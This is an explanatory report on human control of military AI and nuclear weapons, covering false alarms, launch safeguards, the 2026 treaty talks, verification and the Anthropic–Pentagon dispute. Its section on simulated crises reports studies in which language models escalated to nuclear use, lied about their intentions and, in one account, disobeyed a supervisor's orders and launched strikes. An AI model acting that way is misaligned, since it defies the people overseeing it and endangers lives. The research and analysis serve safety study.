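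- Locking a fire-control radar onto an aircraft. This kind of radar guides missiles and shells, so the aircraft's crew may think a shot is about to follow. Japan accused a South Korean destroyer of doing this to a patrol plane in December 2018. South Korea denied it, and the two governments argued about it for more than five years.
- Moving closer to a border. In June 2019 Iran shot down an unarmed American surveillance drone that it said had entered its airspace. The United States said the drone was over international waters, and President Trump approved a retaliatory strike before calling it off.

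The Pentagon's main rules on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, barely cover these actions. The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems "that are not weapon systems", so it would not apply to a surveillance drone that chose its own route along a border or a computer that announced a missile attack. A destroyer's fire-control radar is part of a weapon system, but the directive's senior review is for weapons that select and engage targets, and tracking an aircraft without firing is not an engagement.

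A rule for sensors could depend on whether another force can detect the action. Software could watch and label without approval, but an officer would have to approve a radar lock or a flight past a set line, except in self-defence. Suppose a drone patrols 20 km from a border and could get a clearer picture from 10 km. Flying closer could start a crisis, while waiting for approval risks only a worse picture. If the drone loses its link, it should stay 20 km away.

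Declaring an attack fits this rule badly, because a late warning may be useless. Nuclear early warning is the extreme case.

### Four false alarms

American warning officers dealt with false indications every day. Satellites detect the heat of a burning rocket motor, and they have to be sensitive enough to catch every launch, so they also react to other heat sources. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted the conferences that officers held to assess warnings between January 1979 and June 1980.

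| Type of conference | Who took part | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat | Duty officers | 147 |
| Threat assessment | More senior officers as well | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior personnel, including the president | 0 |

Officers had to assess a possible threat to North America about once every four days. Two of the four threat assessments began with equipment or software errors.

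On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint American and Canadian warning headquarters, showed a huge Soviet attack. Test software simulating an attack had got into the live display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes an account by Robert Gates, who later became CIA director, of what happened in Washington. An aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, by phone and told him that 250 missiles were on their way. Brzezinski knew the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. In a second call, the aide raised the number to 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski planned to ring the president, the aide called again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

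By then NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him. The Union of Concerned Scientists says satellite data had not confirmed the attack after six minutes, and it blames a technician who loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive considers the "wrong tape" story a distortion, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

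A faulty 46-cent chip caused the alarms of June 1980. NORAD constantly sent test messages to other command posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some zeros to twos, so "000" could become "002" or "200".

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later showed more. Bomber crews started their engines. Within minutes, officers at all the command posts decided the data were wrong because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and different posts had received different figures. Even so, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD confirmed there was no threat. Three days later NORAD reproduced the fault while looking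 for its cause, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

NORAD then changed the format of its test messages and added a display of what it was sending to others. The duty officer at Strategic Air Command, who had been under orders to alert the bombers at any sign of attack, now normally had to compare NORAD's message with data direct from the sensors first. This was useful because an opponent can also detect an alert. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had written to President Carter that such errors were "fraught with a tremendous danger".

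The Soviet Union had its own false alarm on 26 September 1983, when a new satellite system reported five American missiles. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered the alarm, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *The Man who Saved the World*. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". Another group of operators had registered no missiles, but his instructions were to go by the computer. He reported a malfunction anyway, and could not be sure he was right until 23 minutes later. He doubted the alert mainly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, according to Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm*.

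Petrov later put the odds that he was right at 50-50. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives reasons to doubt the popular claim that he prevented a nuclear war. That claim assumes Soviet leaders would have retaliated at once, but Soviet procedure was to wait for confirmation of an attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, before ordering a launch. A mistake by Petrov could still have put Soviet forces on higher readiness during one of the tensest periods of the Cold War.

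The danger posed by the Norwegian rocket launch of 25 January 1995 is even more disputed. Norwegian and American scientists launched the rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia in advance, but the notice did not reach the radar crews, who saw what looked like a missile from an American submarine. Such a missile could have blinded Russian radars with a high-altitude explosion before a larger attack. Within minutes, the crews' tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

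President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase", the terminal for communicating with his commanders, for the first time. A former CIA official called the incident the most dangerous moment of the missile age. But Podvig told Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) that the alarm probably never reached Yeltsin, and that officials may have staged the briefcase scene a day later. He rated the danger three out of ten because Russia's system is not designed to respond to a single missile.

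### Two sensors, two people and a lock

The American system checks satellite warnings against ground radars, which detect the missile itself some minutes after launch. Sunlight on a cloud might cause a false satellite warning, but it would not produce a radar track.

Checking a warning by radar takes time. A land-based missile needs about 30 minutes to fly between continents, which leaves time for the check, but a missile from a submarine close to the coast could hit command posts and radars much sooner.

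Two good sensors are also not enough if their data pass through the same faulty equipment. In 1980 the satellites and radars worked correctly, but officers who saw only NORAD's message could not have known that. The error could be discovered because some sensors also sent data directly to the officers' command posts, so the separate lines were as important as the separate sensors.

Other safeguards prevent people from using a weapon without permission. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with an American nuclear weapon or carry out a launch alone. In a Minuteman missile control centre, two officers must turn their keys together, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. A launch normally also needs a second crew in another centre.

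Electronic locks, which the US military calls permissive action links, keep a warhead from arming until someone enters a code. The United States began fitting these locks in the 1960s, partly because it kept weapons in allied countries whose soldiers might seize them. The Soviet Union at first kept warheads away from their missiles, in the custody of a separate organisation whose staff had to deliver and install them.

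None of these measures protects against a genuine order based on a false alarm. If a president believed the false warning and sent valid codes, the two officers would turn their keys and the locks would open. The two-person rule does not apply to the American president, who can order a launch alone. Podvig thinks the Soviet leader almost certainly could not do so. The procedure probably required a conference call with the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.

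### Always and never

Nuclear weapons must always fire when authorised and never otherwise, a requirement the political scientist Peter Feaver called the always/never dilemma. Each added lock, code or person makes an unauthorised launch less likely, but is also something that could fail when a real order arrives.

The two aims have sometimes clashed. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, said that until 1977 the Air Force kept the missiles' unlocking code at eight zeros so that crews could launch without delay. The Air Force denied it. If Blair was right, the lock provided almost no protection.

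Soviet planners wanted the chance of an unauthorised launch to be about as low as that of a catastrophic asteroid collision. In peacetime, the missiles could not carry out a launch order until the leadership had sent a "preliminary command" that switched on the necessary links.

An American strike could still kill the leaders before they could order retaliation. The Soviet answer was Perimeter, a system of rockets that would fly over the country and transmit launch orders directly to the missile silos. The preliminary command would also authorise a reserve command post to give the order, but only if the post detected nuclear explosions and had lost contact with the leadership and the General Staff.

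Perimeter is often called the "Dead Hand" because, in one proposed mode, the order would go out automatically once those conditions were met. Podvig writes that the idea lacked support among Soviet leaders and that the system never operated this way, so someone in the chain of command still had to assess the situation. The National Security Archive describes a semi-automatic system in which a few officers in a bunker would launch the rockets. Those officers would have had much less information than a president.

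*Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out the case for such automation, though it notes that very few scholars support it. A country may deter an attack more effectively if it is sure its weapons will outlast its leaders. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experimental research in which automation made nuclear threats seem more credible because it reduced human control. But reduced control would also leave people less able to correct a mistake.

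Perimeter also let leaders who trusted it wait for explosions before retaliating, because retaliation no longer depended on their survival. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. On those figures, waiting would mean losing many missiles but not the ability to retaliate. If launching on a false alarm is 1,000 times as bad as losing those missiles, the cost-ratio rule sets the threshold for launching at 99.9% certainty. A satellite warning alone seems unlikely to justify that much confidence.

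The American approach was stricter about who could decide to launch but looser about the evidence of an attack. The president kept the decision, but in the late 1970s planners added an option to launch while an attack was under way. Blair thought this weakened the older safeguard of confirming the attack first. Russia's written doctrine has also moved in this direction. The 2020 version allows nuclear use once Russia has reliable data that ballistic missiles have been launched at it, and a 2024 amendment extended this to massive launches of other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects that the actual procedures have changed little and that the wording may partly serve to make attackers uncertain.

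### Promises of human control

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France jointly promised to keep human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons. In May 2024 an American official urged China and Russia to make a similar promise. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

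The second promise, the Biden–Xi statement, is narrower because it covers only the decision itself, so a country could automate its whole warning system and still comply. The first promise also covers "informing" the decision, which could include the satellite data, the computer that analyses them and the summary that reaches the president.

American law is also limited. A 2023 bill would have banned federal spending on nuclear launches by autonomous systems without meaningful human control, but Congress did not pass it. The defence policy law for fiscal year 2025 states that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders. This is a statement of policy, and it barely addresses the evidence behind an order.

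By August 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, had promised human control in some form, according to Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. None of these promises is a treaty or comes with inspections.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

No government has proposed letting a language model order a nuclear launch, but militaries are starting to use these models for analysis, which could shape the options that leaders see. Researchers have therefore tested how the models respond to nuclear crises.

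Payne had three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, and they could lie. The program occasionally replaced a side's choice with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident, and only that side knew it was an accident.

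At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for battlefield targets, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 rarely used nuclear weapons in games without a deadline but used them in every game with one. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases the accident rule escalated less extreme choices by GPT-5.2.

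The setting was artificial, with fictional states and rules for winning. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline. People did not play the same games, so we can't tell how much more aggressive the models were than people would have been.

Jensen and colleagues found a much lower rate of nuclear use in a simpler test. They asked eight models to choose between fixed options in 151 scenarios, varying the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time. Nuclear threats made up 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

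Part of the gap comes from counting games instead of decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or roughly 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. The pressure in Payne's scenarios may explain much of the rest.

Inconsistency may be a bigger problem than aggression in an AI adviser. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same crisis question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, the model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States, though some of that difference may reflect real doctrines. The test had no correct answers, did not compare models with humans, and left out choices such as asking for more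 information.

Even the language a model reasons in can change its advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision in a board game and ran each version 30 times. Each model's side had nuclear weapons, the opponent could not retaliate, and launching guaranteed victory. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched.

| Position of the model's side | Prompt in English | Prompt in Japanese |
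|---|---|---|
| Losing | 97% | 90% |
| Level | 93% | 17% |
| Winning | 40% | 0% |

Telling the model to reason in Japanese had a large effect even when the prompt was in English. But five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. Because the game rewarded launching and did not mention casualties, the launch rates do not predict what a model would advise in a real crisis, but they do show that testing a model in one language is not enough.

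An instruction not to launch may also be a weak safeguard. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) describes 14,400 simulations in which models took catastrophic actions by themselves, and stronger reasoning often increased the risk. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), apparently describing the same research, reports that some models disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes. An electronic lock is safer than an instruction if the model cannot access the code.

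### When machines supply all the evidence

Supporters of a human launch decision can point out that people stopped all four false alarms. After the 1980 alarms, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that another malfunction was possible but that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the human part of the system had worked.

People could do this because they had other evidence to check the alarm against. In 1979 other warning systems showed nothing, and in 1980 the sensors contradicted NORAD's messages. Most of this evidence also came from machines, but the main exception was Petrov's belief that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles.

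AI could make such contradictions harder to see. Suppose a program merges satellite and radar data and reports a 97% chance of an attack. If the radar has detected nothing, the president needs to know that, but the single figure doesn't show it. The 1980 error was easy to recognise because the numbers made no sense. The 1979 simulation was more convincing because its designers had meant it to look like a real attack, and it came within a minute of reaching the president. A program that has learned what attacks look like might make similarly convincing mistakes.

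Better software could also prevent false alarms, as *Out of the Loop Again* acknowledges. It might have recognised the sunlight that triggered the Soviet missile warning in 1983. But nobody has data from a real nuclear attack to check a program's stated confidence against, and operators get little practice in doubting a system that is almost never wrong.

Training may help the officers who assess warnings. Kahn and colleagues found that West Point cadets followed AI advice less readily than civilians did. But the researchers warn that reducing excessive trust in machines does not automatically reduce excessive distrust. Hart and Goldwater had a similar worry about the officers who dismissed false data in 1980. They asked whether those officers would have recognised a real attack if one had followed.

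The political scientist Scott Sagan thinks officials found these episodes too reassuring. The same faults could have had worse results during a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. People caught these four false alarms, but four cases are too few to show that they would catch the next one.

A promise of human control should therefore cover the warning evidence as well as the launch order. Leaders should receive the readings from each type of sensor over separate communication lines, and should not count an AI summary of the same data as confirmation. Even then, a president with three to seven minutes to decide can do little more than accept or reject what the officers report. Waiting for explosions before retaliating would remove most of that time pressure, but the country would lose some land-based missiles. A country with submarines hidden at sea can better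 withstand that loss, as long as someone with the authority to order retaliation survives.

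## Can the rules be enforced?

There are no inspections to check compliance with the rules for autonomous weapons or with promises to keep nuclear weapons under human control. Governments disagree about whether a treaty would help.

### Existing law or a new treaty

Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* that Russia and the United States oppose new binding rules because they think existing law is enough. The law of war already applies to autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) points out that many states also have a legal duty to review new weapons before using them.

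日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026) summarises a working paper of 4 November 2026 in which the United States argued that states can revise a non-binding document more easily as technology changes, and can apply it at once without waiting for ratification. The United States also argued that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Breaking Defense (2023) reports an older American worry that a treaty would hold back only the countries that obey it.

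Supporters of a treaty reply that nobody wrote the laws of war with automated targeting in mind. They also fear that military competition will weaken any non-binding rule. If one army waits for a person to approve each attack and its enemy does not, the first army has a reason to stop waiting. A defence ministry can also change its own policy without outside approval. The Pentagon did so in 2023, when it dropped the clause that barred some drones from picking new targets after losing contact.

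Existing law does not require a person to approve each attack, so an army can legally remove the approval step as long as its attacks remain lawful. That is acceptable to someone who wants only to prevent unlawful attacks, but not to someone who thinks a person must make the decision.

The argument about competition depends on the chance of getting caught as well as on the law. Suppose dropping the approval step gives an army an advantage worth 10, and getting caught does it 50 worth of harm through sanctions, lost allies or a rival that drops its own approval step. The army then expects to gain from cheating unless the chance of getting caught is above 20% (10 ÷ 50). If the chance is only 5%, the harm has to exceed 200 to deter cheating. A treaty mainly increases the harm from getting caught, so it does much less good if nobody can detect a violation.

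Competition can weaken binding rules too. Le Poidevin notes that European countries have recently withdrawn from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because of Russian threats. But a state has to leave a treaty openly, which warns its neighbours, whereas it can change an internal policy in secret.

### The November 2026 review conference

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. Its members add rules through protocols, separate agreements that bind only the states that join them. The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating a protocol on autonomous weapons.

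On 29 October, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted for a resolution urging the convention's members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and China was among nine that abstained.

Support for a binding treaty is harder to count. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour and about a dozen opposed, according to *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026). Jurist reports that, at the conference, the coalition counted 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. A smaller group was ready to negotiate on the basis of the existing Geneva draft. This group grew from the 42 member states that backed a working paper by Brazil, Belgium, Ireland, Norway and Switzerland (2025) to more than 70 states by August 2026, according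 to Stop Killer Robots (2026).

There were three proposals before the conference. In one of these, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama called for a draft protocol within a year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). In another, Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, suggested taking two years (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

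| | Intended result | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Schialer | A protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Adopted decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

Russia blocked the conference's agenda on the first day, and the member states never formally adopted one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the last night. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday 21 November, the text on the screen still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

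Løvold favours a treaty and the talks were private, so who objected to which words is less certain. But the published result matches his account. Under the adopted final document, the group of government experts is to draw up an instrument by consensus in 2027 and 2028, without prejudging its nature. The group will also recommend whether member states should adopt the text as a binding protocol. It next meets from 1 to 5 March 2027.

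The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both reactions are reasonable. Under its previous mandate, the group could only assemble elements for a possible instrument, and now it has to write the instrument itself. But it must adopt its report by consensus, so the United States or Russia can still block a recommendation for a binding protocol in 2028.

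The conference also endorsed the elements that the experts had agreed in September. They include versions of the earlier draft's advance limits and the principle that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, but not the ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC complained that the experts had mostly restated general principles of existing law because they could not agree on specific prohibitions.

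Governments that want stricter rules could write a treaty elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Robert in den Bosch, who chaired the experts, warned in March that some might. Such a treaty would avoid the veto but would not bind states that stayed out. Japan's government argued in 2024 that effective rules need the participation of countries with advanced technology, and that the rules should not be legally binding. Its concern about participation is understandable, since Russia and North Korea voted against the October resolution and China abstained, and a treaty without these neighbours would restrict Japan's weapons but not theirs.

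### Why human control is hard to verify

Arms inspectors cannot count approvals the way they count missiles, silos and tanks, because the approval step in a modern weapon is often only a few lines of software.

Suppose a drone finds a tank, sends its operator a picture and waits for a coded "yes". An engineer then changes one setting so that the drone treats ten seconds of silence as a "yes". The operator was "in the loop", because the drone needed approval to attack, but is now only "on the loop", able to stop an attack but not required to approve it. With another change, the drone stops sending the picture. Neither change affects how the drone looks or flies, or what it weighs, so an army could show inspectors the first version and load the third the next day.

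If a drone has no antenna or cable, nobody can approve a target while it is flying, which is partly why investigators in Zaporizhzhia suspected that the Russian drones there were flying without pilots. But an antenna does not show that a drone waits for approval before attacking. Banning onboard computers that recognise targets would be easier to check, but it would also ban drones that use them only to finish an attack their pilot has chosen.

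Inspecting the software would help more, but armies have good reasons to refuse. An enemy that knew a weapon's target profile could build decoys to match it or disguise its vehicles to avoid it. The inspectors' findings would also go out of date with the next software update.

Negotiators in Geneva have paid little attention to this problem. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, some participants at consultations in January 2026 complained that the draft no longer included earlier wording on predictability, reliability and traceability. Traceability means that investigators can reconstruct how a system came to act as it did. Without it, they may be unable to tell an unapproved attack from an approved one that went wrong.

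### Tamper-evident records

One remedy is for each weapon system to keep a tamper-evident record of every approval. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested using records to demonstrate human control.

For each attack, the control station in such a system could save the picture the operator saw, the operator's identity, the time and the decision. A program would then calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters any part of the record. Each new record would include the hash of the one before. If someone later edited record 40, its hash would no longer match the copy in record 41.

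An army that controlled the whole chain could edit a record and then recalculate every hash. To prevent this, it would send the latest hash each day to an outside body, such as a treaty organisation. The hash would not reveal the targets. If investigators asked about a particular strike, the army would hand over the relevant records, and the outside body could check that they matched the hash it received at the time.

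This would show that the army had not changed its records afterwards, but not that they were true or complete, since it could carry out unapproved attacks without recording them. Inspectors could look for missing attacks by comparing the records with the army's stock of munitions. If 500 munitions left the store, 30 came back and the records show 450 used in attacks, inspectors can ask about the other 20. Where jamming is heavy, though, hundreds of drones may crash without attacking anything, and an army could easily hide a few unrecorded attacks among those losses.

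Software could generate false approvals. Requiring each operator to use a personal electronic key would make this harder, but an operator could leave the key plugged in and walk away. Even a genuine approval does not show that the operator looked at the evidence.

A physical lock would be easier to inspect than a whole weapon's software. A small separate circuit could keep the warhead's fuse unarmed until it received a code from the operator, much like the electronic lock on a nuclear weapon. Inspectors would have to understand only that circuit. But an army could enter the codes before launch, approving a whole mission instead of each attack. It would also be tempted to remove the lock where jamming blocked the codes.

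A security chip could also report the hash of the software the weapon is running, so that inspectors can compare it with the hash of a version they have already examined. The chip would reveal a changed setting only if the hash covered the settings too. Inspectors would also have to trust a chip that the inspected country had probably installed.

All these methods are easier to use inside a country than between rivals. A legislature's auditors can hold security clearances and read secret records, which no government would show to an enemy during a war. The targeting records in the US Senate committee's draft bill could therefore do some good without a treaty, but they would not reassure China or Russia, which could not see them.

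### The counter-drone memo

Officials who enforce safeguards may face pressure from their own superiors. In a memo dated 5 November 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth told officials to log any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction". They must report each case to the task force that coordinates the Pentagon's defences against drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). "Protection against the threat of drones will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions," Hegseth wrote.

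The memo followed a surge of unauthorised drone flights over American bases. It aims to speed up buying and fielding equipment, and Vincent reports no change to who approves an individual shot. The memo keeps legal reviews, and officials must still send completed ones to the Pentagon's lawyers, although the corrected version removed a line about coordinating a "fielding review" with a particular deputy general counsel.

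Recording the harm from delay is sensible, because accident records usually understate the harm from holding fire. But Vincent describes no matching record of the risk of acting. Suppose an official refuses ten requests because the equipment has not passed its tests near an airport. The official's file shows ten risks of inaction, but not the risk that a faulty system would have hit an airliner. A colleague who approved all ten has no risks on file unless something goes wrong. The Pentagon could correct this by also requiring officials to record the main risk of each approval.

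### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can try to impose limits that the law does not. Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, was willing to help the military fight wars, but not to let it use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human involvement in the decision, according to Open Magazine's *The Claude War* (2026). The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. The dispute ended a $200 million contract, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) notes that this label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

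Courts have ruled both ways on the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. On 27 August 2026 federal judge Rita Lin ruled for the company, calling the measures "illegal and baseless", according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026) reports that her order permanently blocked the measures but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026) reports that the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label in late September, with one judge dissenting, and that Anthropic was considering its options.

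Lin sits in California, and appeals against her rulings go to a different court, so the Washington judges did not directly overturn her decision. It is not entirely clear how the two rulings fit together, but the later one upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic from military contracts, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports. No later ruling appears to have changed that as of early December.

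The Pentagon's position has a reasonable basis. Voters can remove a government but not a company's managers, and an army cannot easily rely on a supplier that might object during a war. But a promise to use AI only lawfully does not guarantee that a human will approve risky actions, since American law does not generally ban fully autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09 lets officials approve them.

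A company's refusal is a weak safeguard because the Pentagon can buy from a competitor. It would work better if most of the capable suppliers insisted on the same limits, but the label makes that less likely by showing them what might happen to them if they refuse.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. "SI" is short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.

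Trump said the two countries needed "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account said they should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke (2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

These statements are too vague for anyone to enforce. Under Britain's policy, a person could be "involved" just by setting a weapon's limits beforehand. China's phrase sounds stricter, but it covers AI in general and does not specify which military decisions a person must make. A written agreement could at least name those decisions. Each government could then ask the other to explain an apparent violation.

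### Evidence that a rule is being kept

The evidence investigators need depends on the rule. If a rule limits where and for how long a weapon may operate, they can compare the place and time of each impact with the commander's orders. If a rule bans target profiles that represent people, they can examine recovered computers and the pictures that engineers used to train the software. Even an enemy can collect some of this evidence from wreckage, as Ukraine did in Zaporizhzhia.

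A rule that a person must approve each attack is harder to check from outside. If an army's drones need approval for each target, as it claims, their attacks on new targets should almost stop wherever an enemy has jammed every radio link to their operators. If the attacks continue at the same rate, the drones are probably choosing targets without approval. Observers would have to rule out control through fibre-optic cables, which can't be jammed, and targets that operators had approved before the jamming began.

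An auditor can also check staffing. A unit with too few reviewers for the number of attacks it makes cannot be following its own procedure. Having enough reviewers does not prove that they check properly, so the auditor would also want the rejection rates and the results of tests with planted errors.

The best evidence would come from auditors who choose the records themselves, because flawless records picked by the army would prove very little. If 1% of attacks lacked a valid approval, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. If 5% did, a sample of 59 would give the same chance. The calculation works only if every attack has a record, so auditors would also need the munitions count to check for unrecorded attacks.
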